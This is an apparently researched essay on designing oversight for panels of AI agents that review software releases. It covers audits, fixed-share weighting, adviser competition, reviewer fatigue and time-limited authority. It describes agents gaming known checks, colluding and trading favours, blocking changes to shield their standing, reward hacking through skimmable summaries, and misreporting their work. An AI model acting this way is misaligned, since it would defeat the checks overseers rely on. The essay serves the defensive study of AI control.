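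Instructions to ignore status helped less than they seemed to. When Vijjini and colleagues told GPT-5 not to be biased by status, the gap in persuasion success rates shrank from 2.5 percentage points to 0.2. But the rates fell to 1.6% and 1.8%, so the model had become almost impossible to persuade. An agent like that would ignore colleagues of any rank, even those with decisive evidence.

### Evidence, labels and rewards

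Huang and colleagues found that warnings in the instructions often didn't stop agents from exploiting each other. They recommend audits and reporting rules that reward honesty, but didn't test either.

The most direct defence is to require evidence that others can verify. If the second drone in the drone experiment could have looked up the true value of one random cell per round, it would have had about a 96% chance of catching at least one false report over four rounds, given the average rate of false reports. For the release, the arbiter or a program should choose the tests, and A should hand over complete results instead of a summary. Verified evidence also leaves less room for rhetoric, which can sway judges even when the facts stay the same.

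Whether A reports all its results matters as much as whether it reports them truthfully. Suppose the arbiter requires ten tests and treats every missing result as a failure. A then gains by showing every test that passed, so it can't hide a failure by leaving it out. This rule doesn't work if A can plausibly claim that a test never ran. Such a claim is easier to check for AI agents than for human experts, because the system can record every command the agents run and every file they open.

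A will also adapt to any check that it expects. Suppose the arbiter runs the traffic replay from the earlier example after A's test, and the replay exposes 80% of unsafe changes without false alarms. If A still lets through three in seven unsafe changes, then out of every 100 changes, 6 unsafe ones reach users, and the arbiter is right 94% of the time. But if A knows about the replay, it can pass every change. A change that survives the replay is 68% likely to be safe even if A's report carries no information, so the arbiter approves it. As a result, 14 unsafe changes reach users, and the arbiter is right 86% of the time, the same as with the replay alone. A designer should therefore judge the system by the checks that A can't influence.

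A system loses almost nothing by removing status labels. The agent that audits a plan can see the plan and the evidence without knowing who wrote the plan. If A deserves extra weight, a program can apply it when counting the votes, without telling the other agents about A's status. The designer can test whether labels matter in a given system by running past cases twice, with the same report under different names, and counting how many verdicts change.

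The designer can also change what A gains. Suppose A earns one point per approval and loses $k$ points when an approved change turns out to be unsafe, and the team discovers a share $d$ of unsafe releases. If A thinks a change is unsafe with probability $q$, recommending approval is worth $1 - qdk$ to A, so A does it only if

$$q < \frac{1}{dk}.$$

If an outage is eight times as bad as a delay, A should recommend approval only when the chance of an outage is below 1 in 9. If the team discovers 80% of unsafe releases, the penalty has to be $9/0.8$, or about 11 points. With a penalty of one point, A would gain from approving even changes it knows to be unsafe. The larger penalty works only if A responds to the reward as intended and can't influence which failures the team discovers. Rewarding A only for the accuracy of the final decision would be simpler, but it has the same weakness.

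### Advisers with different goals

A designer who can't make any single adviser honest may still benefit from making several compete. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) proved in *Emergent Alignment via Competition* that a user can do as well with several misaligned advisers as with a perfectly aligned one, if her goals are a mix of theirs. In one of their examples, a doctor consults AI systems sponsored by drug companies. Each system prefers better treatment but also favours its sponsor's drug. If every relevant company has a system on the market, averaging the systems' goals cancels out the favouritism and leaves the doctor's own goal.

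For the release, suppose A always prefers to ship and a rival always prefers to hold, but each cares more about its side when that side is right:

| Payoff | Ship, safe | Ship, unsafe | Hold, safe | Hold, unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Rival | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Sum | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The sum is 2 for every right decision and 1 for every wrong one, which matches what the arbiter wants. But having two sides isn't enough. If each acts as though it were the only adviser, A uses its weak test and the rival says nothing, because the arbiter holds everything by default. The arbiter is then right 70% of the time, the same as with no advice. Collina and colleagues give a courtroom version of this failure.

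The result changes once the advisers take each other into account. The rival gains by pointing out the unsafe changes that passed A's test, because the arbiter then holds them. If the rival tries to keep the arbiter in doubt about a safe change, A gains by proving it safe.

The general proof is short. Let $u$ be the user's payoff, $U_i$ the payoff of adviser $i$, and $w_i$ weights that are at least zero and add up to 1. The assumption is that, for every decision and every state of the world,

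$$\Big|\sum_i w_i U_i + c - u\Big| \le \varepsilon,$$

where $c$ is any constant. Now take a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which no adviser can gain by changing its behaviour alone. Imagine that one adviser switches to the behaviour of a perfectly aligned adviser. The user then gets at least $V$, her payoff with such an adviser, and the outcome is the same whichever adviser switches. Since none of them gains by switching, the weighted average of their payoffs can't rise. But that average matches the user's payoff to within $\varepsilon$, apart from the constant, so $V - \varepsilon \le E[u] + \varepsilon$, and therefore

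$$E[u] \ge V - 2\varepsilon.$$

The user doesn't need to know the weights, but the guarantee weakens quickly as the match gets worse. If a right decision scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the arbiter in the example gets 1.0 with an aligned adviser and 0.7 with none. The theorem guarantees an improvement only if $\varepsilon$ is below 0.15.

The theorem also assumes a lot about the participants. The advisers all have the same evidence, and each commits in advance to a way of responding that the user knows. The user draws the right conclusions from what she hears, and the advisers have found an equilibrium, which can be very hard to compute. Finally, one honest adviser must be able to tell her the best decision without help. A second version drops this last condition by having the user evaluate all the advisers and then consult only the best one.

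For agent A, the most serious problem is the assumption that all advisers have the same evidence. A sequel, *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026), considers advisers who know different things. The guarantee then covers only what the user could get from an aligned adviser who knew just what all the advisers know. If only A has read the logs, the guarantee doesn't cover the information in them, so the rival needs access to them too.

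The sequel also extends the guarantee to several users with different goals, if each adviser can respond differently to each user. If an adviser must use one policy for everyone, it may withhold information from all the users to avoid one user's reaction. A team whose engineers and security staff both rely on A may therefore do better if A reports to each group separately.

### What the simulations tested

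Collina and colleagues tested whether a mix of imperfect models comes closer to a user's goals than any single model. In one test, GPT-4.1 mini stood in for the user and rated 1,000 moral scenarios under one set of instructions, and 100 rewordings of those instructions served as the advisers. The best weighted mix had about 52% less squared error than the best single adviser. When the target was real people's average film ratings, the reduction was 71% to 75%, depending on the kind of mix. A plain average of the advisers did worse on the films than the best single adviser.

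These results make the assumption more plausible, but they measure average error, whereas $\varepsilon$ is the largest error over all decisions. An adviser pool could match the user well on ordinary releases but badly on the rare one that leaks customer data.

In a second set of simulations, the researchers computed equilibria for small games with up to six advisers. The user's payoff never fell below $V - 2\varepsilon$, even in the worst equilibrium, and it was usually higher. Adding a second adviser brought a large gain in most cases. The simulations confirm that the theorem's limit holds, but the advisers were tables of payoffs, so the results don't show that language models would compete this way.

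### Shared bias and collusion

Competition among advisers can't remove a bias they all share. If each of them wants every change approved, any weighted mix of their preferences also favors approving every change. They can all let through the same three in seven of the unsafe changes, and the arbiter is then right 70% of the time whether it consults one adviser or ten.

Collina and colleagues also consider developers who try to give every adviser the user's goals but make independent errors, which average out across advisers. By their formula, about 250 advisers are enough to bring $\varepsilon$ down to 0.1 with 95% certainty when there are two possible decisions and two possible states of the world. But the formula assumes that the errors are independent, and those of capable models often aren't. A designer would do better to give two advisers deliberately different goals than to collect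 many that are supposed to have the same goals.

The theorem covers only what one adviser can gain by acting alone, so it doesn't rule out collusion, but its main condition makes collusion harder. If the user's goals match the mix exactly, the honest outcome gives the advisers the highest possible weighted total. Any agreement that harms the user must therefore leave at least one adviser worse off on that decision, and that adviser could break the agreement by telling the truth. The others would have to compensate it on another decision, for example by supporting it on a release it cares about more.

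Huang and colleagues observed agents trading favours without being told to. Three agents shared a queue for a processor, and an agent that finished a stage of its work could move another agent to the front. The first agent did this for the third in four of six trials, and the third returned the favour equally often. In one log, the third agent explained that reciprocating would "solidify a powerful alliance". The alliances were shorter and did less harm to the agent left out when each favour cost $80.

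In a separate pricing test, three sellers could message each other and had no instructions to cooperate. Prices rose or stayed high in 4 of 15 runs, and three of those four were among the five runs in which the sellers had a patient, long-term character. A designer can make such arrangements harder by giving A and its rival no direct channel and no memory of each other, and by changing which agents are paired. Filtering their messages is a weaker safeguard. In another test, GPT-4o mini agents never got a secret number past a monitoring agent in ten runs, but current models are far more capable.

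The designer can also test for collusion by planting changes that are known to be unsafe and that A has a reason to approve, then counting how often the rival objects.

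## How to keep extra authority from becoming permanent

Planted changes test how A behaves now. Suppose A passes and the team lets it block releases alone. Six months later, the live system starts writing its logs in a new format. A misreads some of them, but it can still block releases alone. This is *entrenchment*, authority that persists after the reason for granting it has gone.

Extra authority can become permanent without anyone having bad intentions. A's old record can outweigh its recent mistakes, and its own verdicts can determine which mistakes people discover. The other agents may start repeating A's conclusions, and the engineers may forget how to judge a release without A.

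### Old successes and new mistakes

The weighted majority algorithm can be set to halve an agent's weight each time it makes a mistake. Suppose that after 100 releases agent A has made 10 mistakes and agent B has made 40. A's weight is then $2^{-10}$ and B's is $2^{-40}$, so A outweighs B by a factor of $2^{30}$, or about a billion. B could catch up in 30 releases if A were wrong and B right every time, but such a sudden collapse is unlikely. If A's accuracy instead drops to 50% while B's stays at 60%, A makes on average one more mistake than B in every ten releases, and B needs about 300 releases to catch up.

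Giving each agent a minimum share of the total weight prevents this. If no agent's share can fall below 1%, A's lead over B can't exceed 99 to 1. Seven failures in a row by A divide that lead by 128, which puts B ahead.

| Lowest share allowed | A's failures in a row until B catches up | Releases until B catches up, if A drops to 50% | Extra mistakes per 1,000 releases if nothing changes |
|---|---|---|---|
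| None | 30 | 300 | 0 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 80 | 0.4 |
| 1% | 7 | 51 | 4 |
| 10% | 4 | 24 | 35 |

The last column assumes that the system follows one agent at random, in proportion to the shares, so it sometimes follows B for no good reason. If the agent with the larger share always decides, even the 10% floor does almost no harm, because B would need a long run of luck to get ahead of A while A is working properly.

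Log-odds weights calculated from an agent's whole record have a milder form of the same problem. If B and C are each right 70% of the time, A should overrule them only if its accuracy is above about 84.5%. If A has been right on 900 of 1,000 releases and its accuracy then drops to 50%, its overall record stays above 84.5% for 160 releases. Counting only the last 200 releases shortens the delay to about 28 releases, but the estimate of A's accuracy is then uncertain by about 4 percentage points either way.

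### The fixed-share method

The floor is a close relative of a method called *fixed share*, from Herbster and Warmuth's *Tracking the Best Expert* (1998). After each question, the system first reduces the weights of the agents that were wrong. Every agent then gives up a small fraction $\alpha$ of its share, which the others divide equally. If $w_i^m$ is agent $i$'s share after the first step and there are $K$ agents, its new share is

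$$w_i = (1-\alpha)\,w_i^m + \frac{\alpha}{K-1}\sum_{j \ne i} w_j^m.$$

The hard floor is a separate technique, the "projection update", which *Adaptive and Efficient Algorithms for Tracking the Best Expert* (2019) describes alongside fixed share. The projection update changes the weights only when one falls too low, whereas fixed share pulls them together after every question. With $\alpha = 1\%$ and accuracies of 90% and 60%, fixed share would leave B with about 7% of the weight on average, not 1%.

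Fixed share can follow a change of leader because it in effect covers every possible history of which agent was best, such as "A for 600 releases, then C". Four agents, 1,000 releases and three changes of leader allow about 18 billion histories, but the method stores only four numbers.

The cost is easiest to calculate when agents state probabilities and the system averages them, with log loss as the score. If one agent is best throughout, fixed share's total loss exceeds that agent's by at most

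$$\ln K + (T-1)\ln\frac{1}{1-\alpha}$$

over $T$ questions. For four agents, 1,000 releases and $\alpha = 1\%$, that is 11.4, compared with 1.4 without sharing. The difference of 10 amounts to giving the right answer a probability of about 89% where the system would otherwise have given it 90%. If the best agent changes once, the limit rises to 17.1, measured against a forecaster who knew when to switch. Without sharing there is no such limit, and the loss can keep growing for as long as the old leader's record protects it. A sensible $\alpha$ is roughly the number of changes the designer expects divided by the number of questions. One expected change per 1,000 releases suggests 0.1%, which lowers the two limits to 2.4 and 10.4.

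A test on real forecasts supports fixed share. *Drive Failure and Lifetime Simulation in the Backblaze Drive Statistics Corpus, 2013-2026* (2026) used it to combine forecasts of how many hard drives would fail. Fixed share beat the best single forecaster at every sharing rate of at least one divided by the number of rounds, by 394 to 420 units of log score on quarterly forecasts. Always following the forecaster with the best record so far did worse than the best single forecaster, by 58 units on quarterly forecasts and 408 on yearly ones. Some of fixed share's gain probably came from averaging the forecasters rather than switching between them, since it also beat the best sequence of forecasters with three switches chosen in hindsight.

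### Blocked releases have no outcome

All these methods need the correct answers, and the team lacks these for the changes that A blocks.

Suppose half of 1,000 changes are unsafe, and A becomes overcautious after the logs change:

| | Safe, shipped | Safe, blocked | Unsafe, shipped | Unsafe, blocked | Shipped changes that were safe | All verdicts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A before | 450 | 50 | 50 | 450 | 90% | 90% |
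| A after | 300 | 200 | 20 | 480 | 94% | 78% |

The team can calculate only the second-to-last column, so A appears to have improved. B gets no credit for recognising that some of the 200 blocked changes were safe. A fixed-share system wouldn't help, because it would adjust the weights using a record that A's own decisions had filtered. An agent that understood this could protect its position by blocking any change on which a rival might prove it wrong.

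The team can fix this problem by auditing a random 10% of the blocked changes to find out whether each was safe. Of the 680 changes that A now blocks, the team would audit 68 and find about 20 safe. Each audited change represents ten blocked changes, so the team would estimate that 200 of the blocked changes were safe, which gives the correct accuracy of 78%. This accuracy estimate has a margin of error of about 7 points, small enough to show that A is no longer right 90% of the time.

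Shipping the 68 changes to see what happens would cause about 48 outages, so the team should replay them on a copy of the system or have an engineer investigate. A replay that exposes only 80% of unsafe changes would miss about 10 of the 48 and make A look worse than it is. The team can correct for this by dividing the number of failures it finds by 0.8.

The selection must be random, and A mustn't know about it in advance. If A or its supporters suggest which blocked changes to review, they can choose the obvious ones. The audit rate can vary as long as every blocked change has some chance of selection. For example, a team could audit 20% of the blocked changes that B, C and D all approved and 5% of the others, counting each audited change as 5 in the first group and 20 in the second.

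Audits should also cover A's account of its own work. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, recommend checking an agent's summary of its work against the raw record of its actions. This requires a record that the agent can't edit.

### A mistake that other agents keep copying

Taking away A's authority doesn't remove the conclusions A has already shared. If A once wrote in the team's shared notes that customers had stopped using the old file format, B, C and D may have copied the claim into their own notes. Each may then treat the others' notes as confirmation.

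Gupta (2026), in *Verification Pulses and the Cost of Escaping Wrong Consensus*, tested how a group recovers from a mistake like this. A shared record had 16 slots, each holding one of two values, and 14 started out wrong. In an ordinary update, a language model read three random slots, with a warning that they could be wrong, and wrote its best guess into a random slot. In a verification, a program wrote the true value into a random slot. Each run had 128 updates, including 12 verifications that were either all at the start, spread evenly through the run, or all at the end. Gupta ran each schedule on 18 tasks with each of two small models, for a total of 108 runs.

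| Slots still wrong at the end | Early checks | Spread checks | Late checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 34% | 60% | 46% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 51% | 42% | 31% |

The results don't show that any schedule is better. Gupta compared early and late checks with spread ones for each model, and all four confidence intervals included zero. For GPT-4.1 mini, early checks left 26 percentage points fewer wrong slots than spread checks, but the interval ran from 54 points fewer to 4 points more. Late checks also have a built-in advantage, because errors are measured right after them. With GPT-4.1 mini, nearly all the slots were wrong until the late checks began, and each slot had a 46% chance of being missed by all 12 random checks, which accounts for the share still wrong at the end.

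Gupta's mathematical model is more informative about why such mistakes last. In the model, each update copies the majority of the three slots it reads, roughly as GPT-4.1 mini did. When 14 of 16 slots are wrong, an update writes the wrong value 96% of the time, so the group overwrites most corrections. When fewer than half are wrong, the same process usually removes the remaining errors. Nine random checks are enough on average to get below half, but the group then recovers only 52% of the time. A 95% chance of recovery requires 23 checks, partly because random checks often hit slots that are already correct.

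A designer can usually avoid the problem. Reading the true value once and writing it to all 16 slots corrects the record immediately. So when a check shows that A was wrong, the system should correct every copy of the claim. To do that, it must have recorded where each agent's beliefs came from. A claim that B copied from A also shouldn't count as B's own verdict in a later vote.

### Reviewers who stop reviewing

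Somebody has to be able to notice that A has become unreliable. Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that working with agents wears down the people who are supposed to notice.

The argument starts with a reviewer who can't read an agent's plans, tool calls and results as fast as it produces them, and who is asked for approval again and again. Most requests are harmless, so people begin approving them without paying attention. Seeing the agent's recommendation first also pulls their own judgment toward it. Mitchell and colleagues illustrate the resulting shortcuts with *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its unit tests.

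Over time, reviewers also lose the skills they need to take over. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an irony of automation. The more a system does by itself, the less practice its operators get at handling its rare failures. Finally, if developers train agents on people's approvals, a tired reviewer's approval counts as success. Training then favours a form of reward hacking in which agents win approval with confident, easily skimmed summaries, which make careful review even less likely.

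Mitchell and colleagues make an argument and review other research, but they don't report a new experiment. Much of the evidence concerns essay writing, chatbots or older kinds of automation, and some of it is developers' own accounts. The evidence makes the loss of skill plausible but doesn't show how fast it happens to people who supervise agents. One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, while an agent asks for permission to act in the middle of a long plan. This difference is real but doesn't rule out adaptation, so a team should measure whether its own reviewers are losing skill.

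Teams can do that directly by planting known errors in A's reports. Suppose a good reviewer catches 90% of them and a worn-out one catches 60%. If the team plants 20 errors and flags any reviewer who misses five or more, it will flag the worn-out reviewer about 95% of the time and the good one about 4% of the time. Mitchell and colleagues suggest a break, a change of task or retraining after missed errors. Teams can also track how long reviews take, but reviewers who know this may simply wait before clicking, and the monitoring is workplace surveillance.

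Engineers can preserve their skills by judging some releases without any AI help and, on others, recording their own view before they see A's. The same two habits would keep B, C and D useful as independent checks on A. Both habits also produce new data on whether A is still better than the alternatives.

Having a reviewer is therefore weak evidence that oversight works. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends measuring whether people detect problems, whether they intervene well, how much of a burden this puts on them and whether the system recovers. It also points out that what reviewers can catch depends on what they see. They can't catch a wrong detail in one command if they approve only a general plan, and they may still miss it if they have to look through hundreds of commands.

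### Limits that don't depend on anyone noticing

Because reviewers and records can both fail, a designer can limit A's authority before A starts work:

- **By subject.** A's authority covers load and compatibility, where the team has tested it, and not security.
- **By reversibility.** A can decide alone when the team can undo the action within minutes. Deleting customer data needs a second approval.
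- **By time.** A's authority ends after 90 days unless the team renews it, and ends immediately if the model, its instructions, its tools or the log format changes.

With a time limit, A goes back to an ordinary vote unless a new test supports renewal, so nobody has to notice a problem, build a case and take A's authority away. If the event that makes A's judgment less reliable is equally likely on any day, then under a 90-day limit A keeps its extra authority for 45 days afterwards on average. A shorter limit reduces this delay but requires more tests, each with about 200 cases.

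Separating advising from acting also helps. A can recommend a release while a program that A can't modify checks the conditions and carries it out. Mitchell and colleagues apply a similar principle to people, saying that whoever reviews the agent's output shouldn't benefit if it's approved. A shouldn't control its own weight, the choice of audits or the records that the auditors use, since control over any of these would let it extend its authority.

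### What developers tell their models about other agents

The limits a designer sets also depend on how agents respond to each other's instructions. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, defines Claude's *principals* as those whose instructions it should give weight to: Anthropic, the operators who build products with Claude, and users. Another AI agent in the conversation normally isn't a principal, so Claude doesn't have to follow its instructions and can treat it with suspicion if it acts with ill intent.

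The exception is an orchestrator, an agent that assigns work to subagents. A Claude orchestrator has the role of operator or user for its Claude subagents, while anything they send back counts as information, not commands. If A is a subagent, the orchestrator considers its message "block this release" as evidence, but if A is the orchestrator, B, C and D have a reason to do what it tells them. Making the best-informed agent the orchestrator therefore gives it far more authority than a heavier vote would. It would be safer to let a simple program or an agent with no stake in the verdict assign the work.

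OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which ranks instructions in a "chain of command". The first version, quoted in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, similarly told models to treat instructions inside tool outputs and quoted text as information. In October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* reorganised the document around five values, including faithfulness to human intent. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the chain of command is essentially unchanged, but the new version says a model shouldn't get around a restriction by delegating the forbidden step to another agent. It also has a new section on supporting oversight, correction and shutdown. However, users can now override the rule about controlling side effects.

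Neither approach gives better-informed agents more authority. In OpenAI's product documentation, *Multi-agent*, the root agent is responsible for combining the subagents' responses and giving the final answer, even if a subagent has read something the root agent hasn't. If more competent agents are to get more weight, the designer has to add that rule.

Both documents describe the developers' aims. Askell and colleagues state that training is difficult and that Claude may not always match the constitution's ideals. An agent that must not ship a release should therefore lack the permissions to do so, regardless of its instructions.

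### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, a category that includes tools for screening job applicants but usually not an internal tool for reviewing code. Mitchell and colleagues summarise it as requiring that overseers be able to watch for anomalies, stay alert to their own tendency to overtrust the system, interpret its outputs, intervene, and override or reverse what it does. The law covers people's authority over a system, not how much weight agents should give each other. But a panel whose weighted verdict took effect before anyone could reverse it would be hard to reconcile with these requirements.

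An agent may also act too fast for a person to follow. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) argues that people can then oversee it by setting limits in advance, and that this is arguably in line with Article 14. It cites a consensus paper from a 2025 research seminar, which recognised that live oversight of highly autonomous systems "may be infeasible" and called guardrails set before deployment a research frontier. People should still be able to stop the system, because whoever sets the limits can't foresee every case.

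### The cost of unused competence

The obvious objection to all such limits is that they waste what A knows. If A is right 90% of the time, requiring B's approval as well lets a less accurate agent hold up a good release. Suppose B is back to its usual 70% accuracy, half of all changes are unsafe, and the agents' errors are independent. In 100 releases, A alone makes 10 mistakes, shipping 5 unsafe changes and holding 5 safe ones. If B must also approve each release, the system ships only 1.5 unsafe changes on average but holds 18.5 safe ones, which doubles the total to 20 mistakes.

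However, the mistakes aren't equally serious. If an outage is eight times as bad as a delay, A alone causes as much harm as 45 delays, and the two together cause as much as 30.5. The second approval is worthwhile whenever an outage is more than about four times as bad as a delay, even if A's record is entirely accurate and A has no goals of its own. This is a good reason to limit A's authority according to how easily a mistake can be undone. When the team can undo a bad release in minutes, A should decide alone, and the limit should apply only where a mistake would do serious harm. If B tends to miss the same faults as A, its approval adds less protection, so an outage would have to be more than four times as bad as a delay to justify requiring it.

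A subtler version of the objection is that fixed rules can't foresee every situation, so a capable agent should judge when to make an exception. Askell and colleagues accept much of this and generally prefer good judgment to rules. But they say rules work better when mistakes have severe consequences, when individual judgment may be too unreliable, or when the lack of a firm commitment would invite manipulation. All three can apply to an agent that knows more than those around it. Agent A can always claim that the logs make this release an exception, and agents that haven't read the logs can't tell whether that is true.

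A can make the limits less of a hindrance by sharing what it knows. In the earlier example of the assistant that had to wait for permission to delete files, waiting lowered the payoff only when the assistant couldn't explain what it had found. If A attaches the relevant log lines to each request, a second reviewer can approve a good release in minutes.
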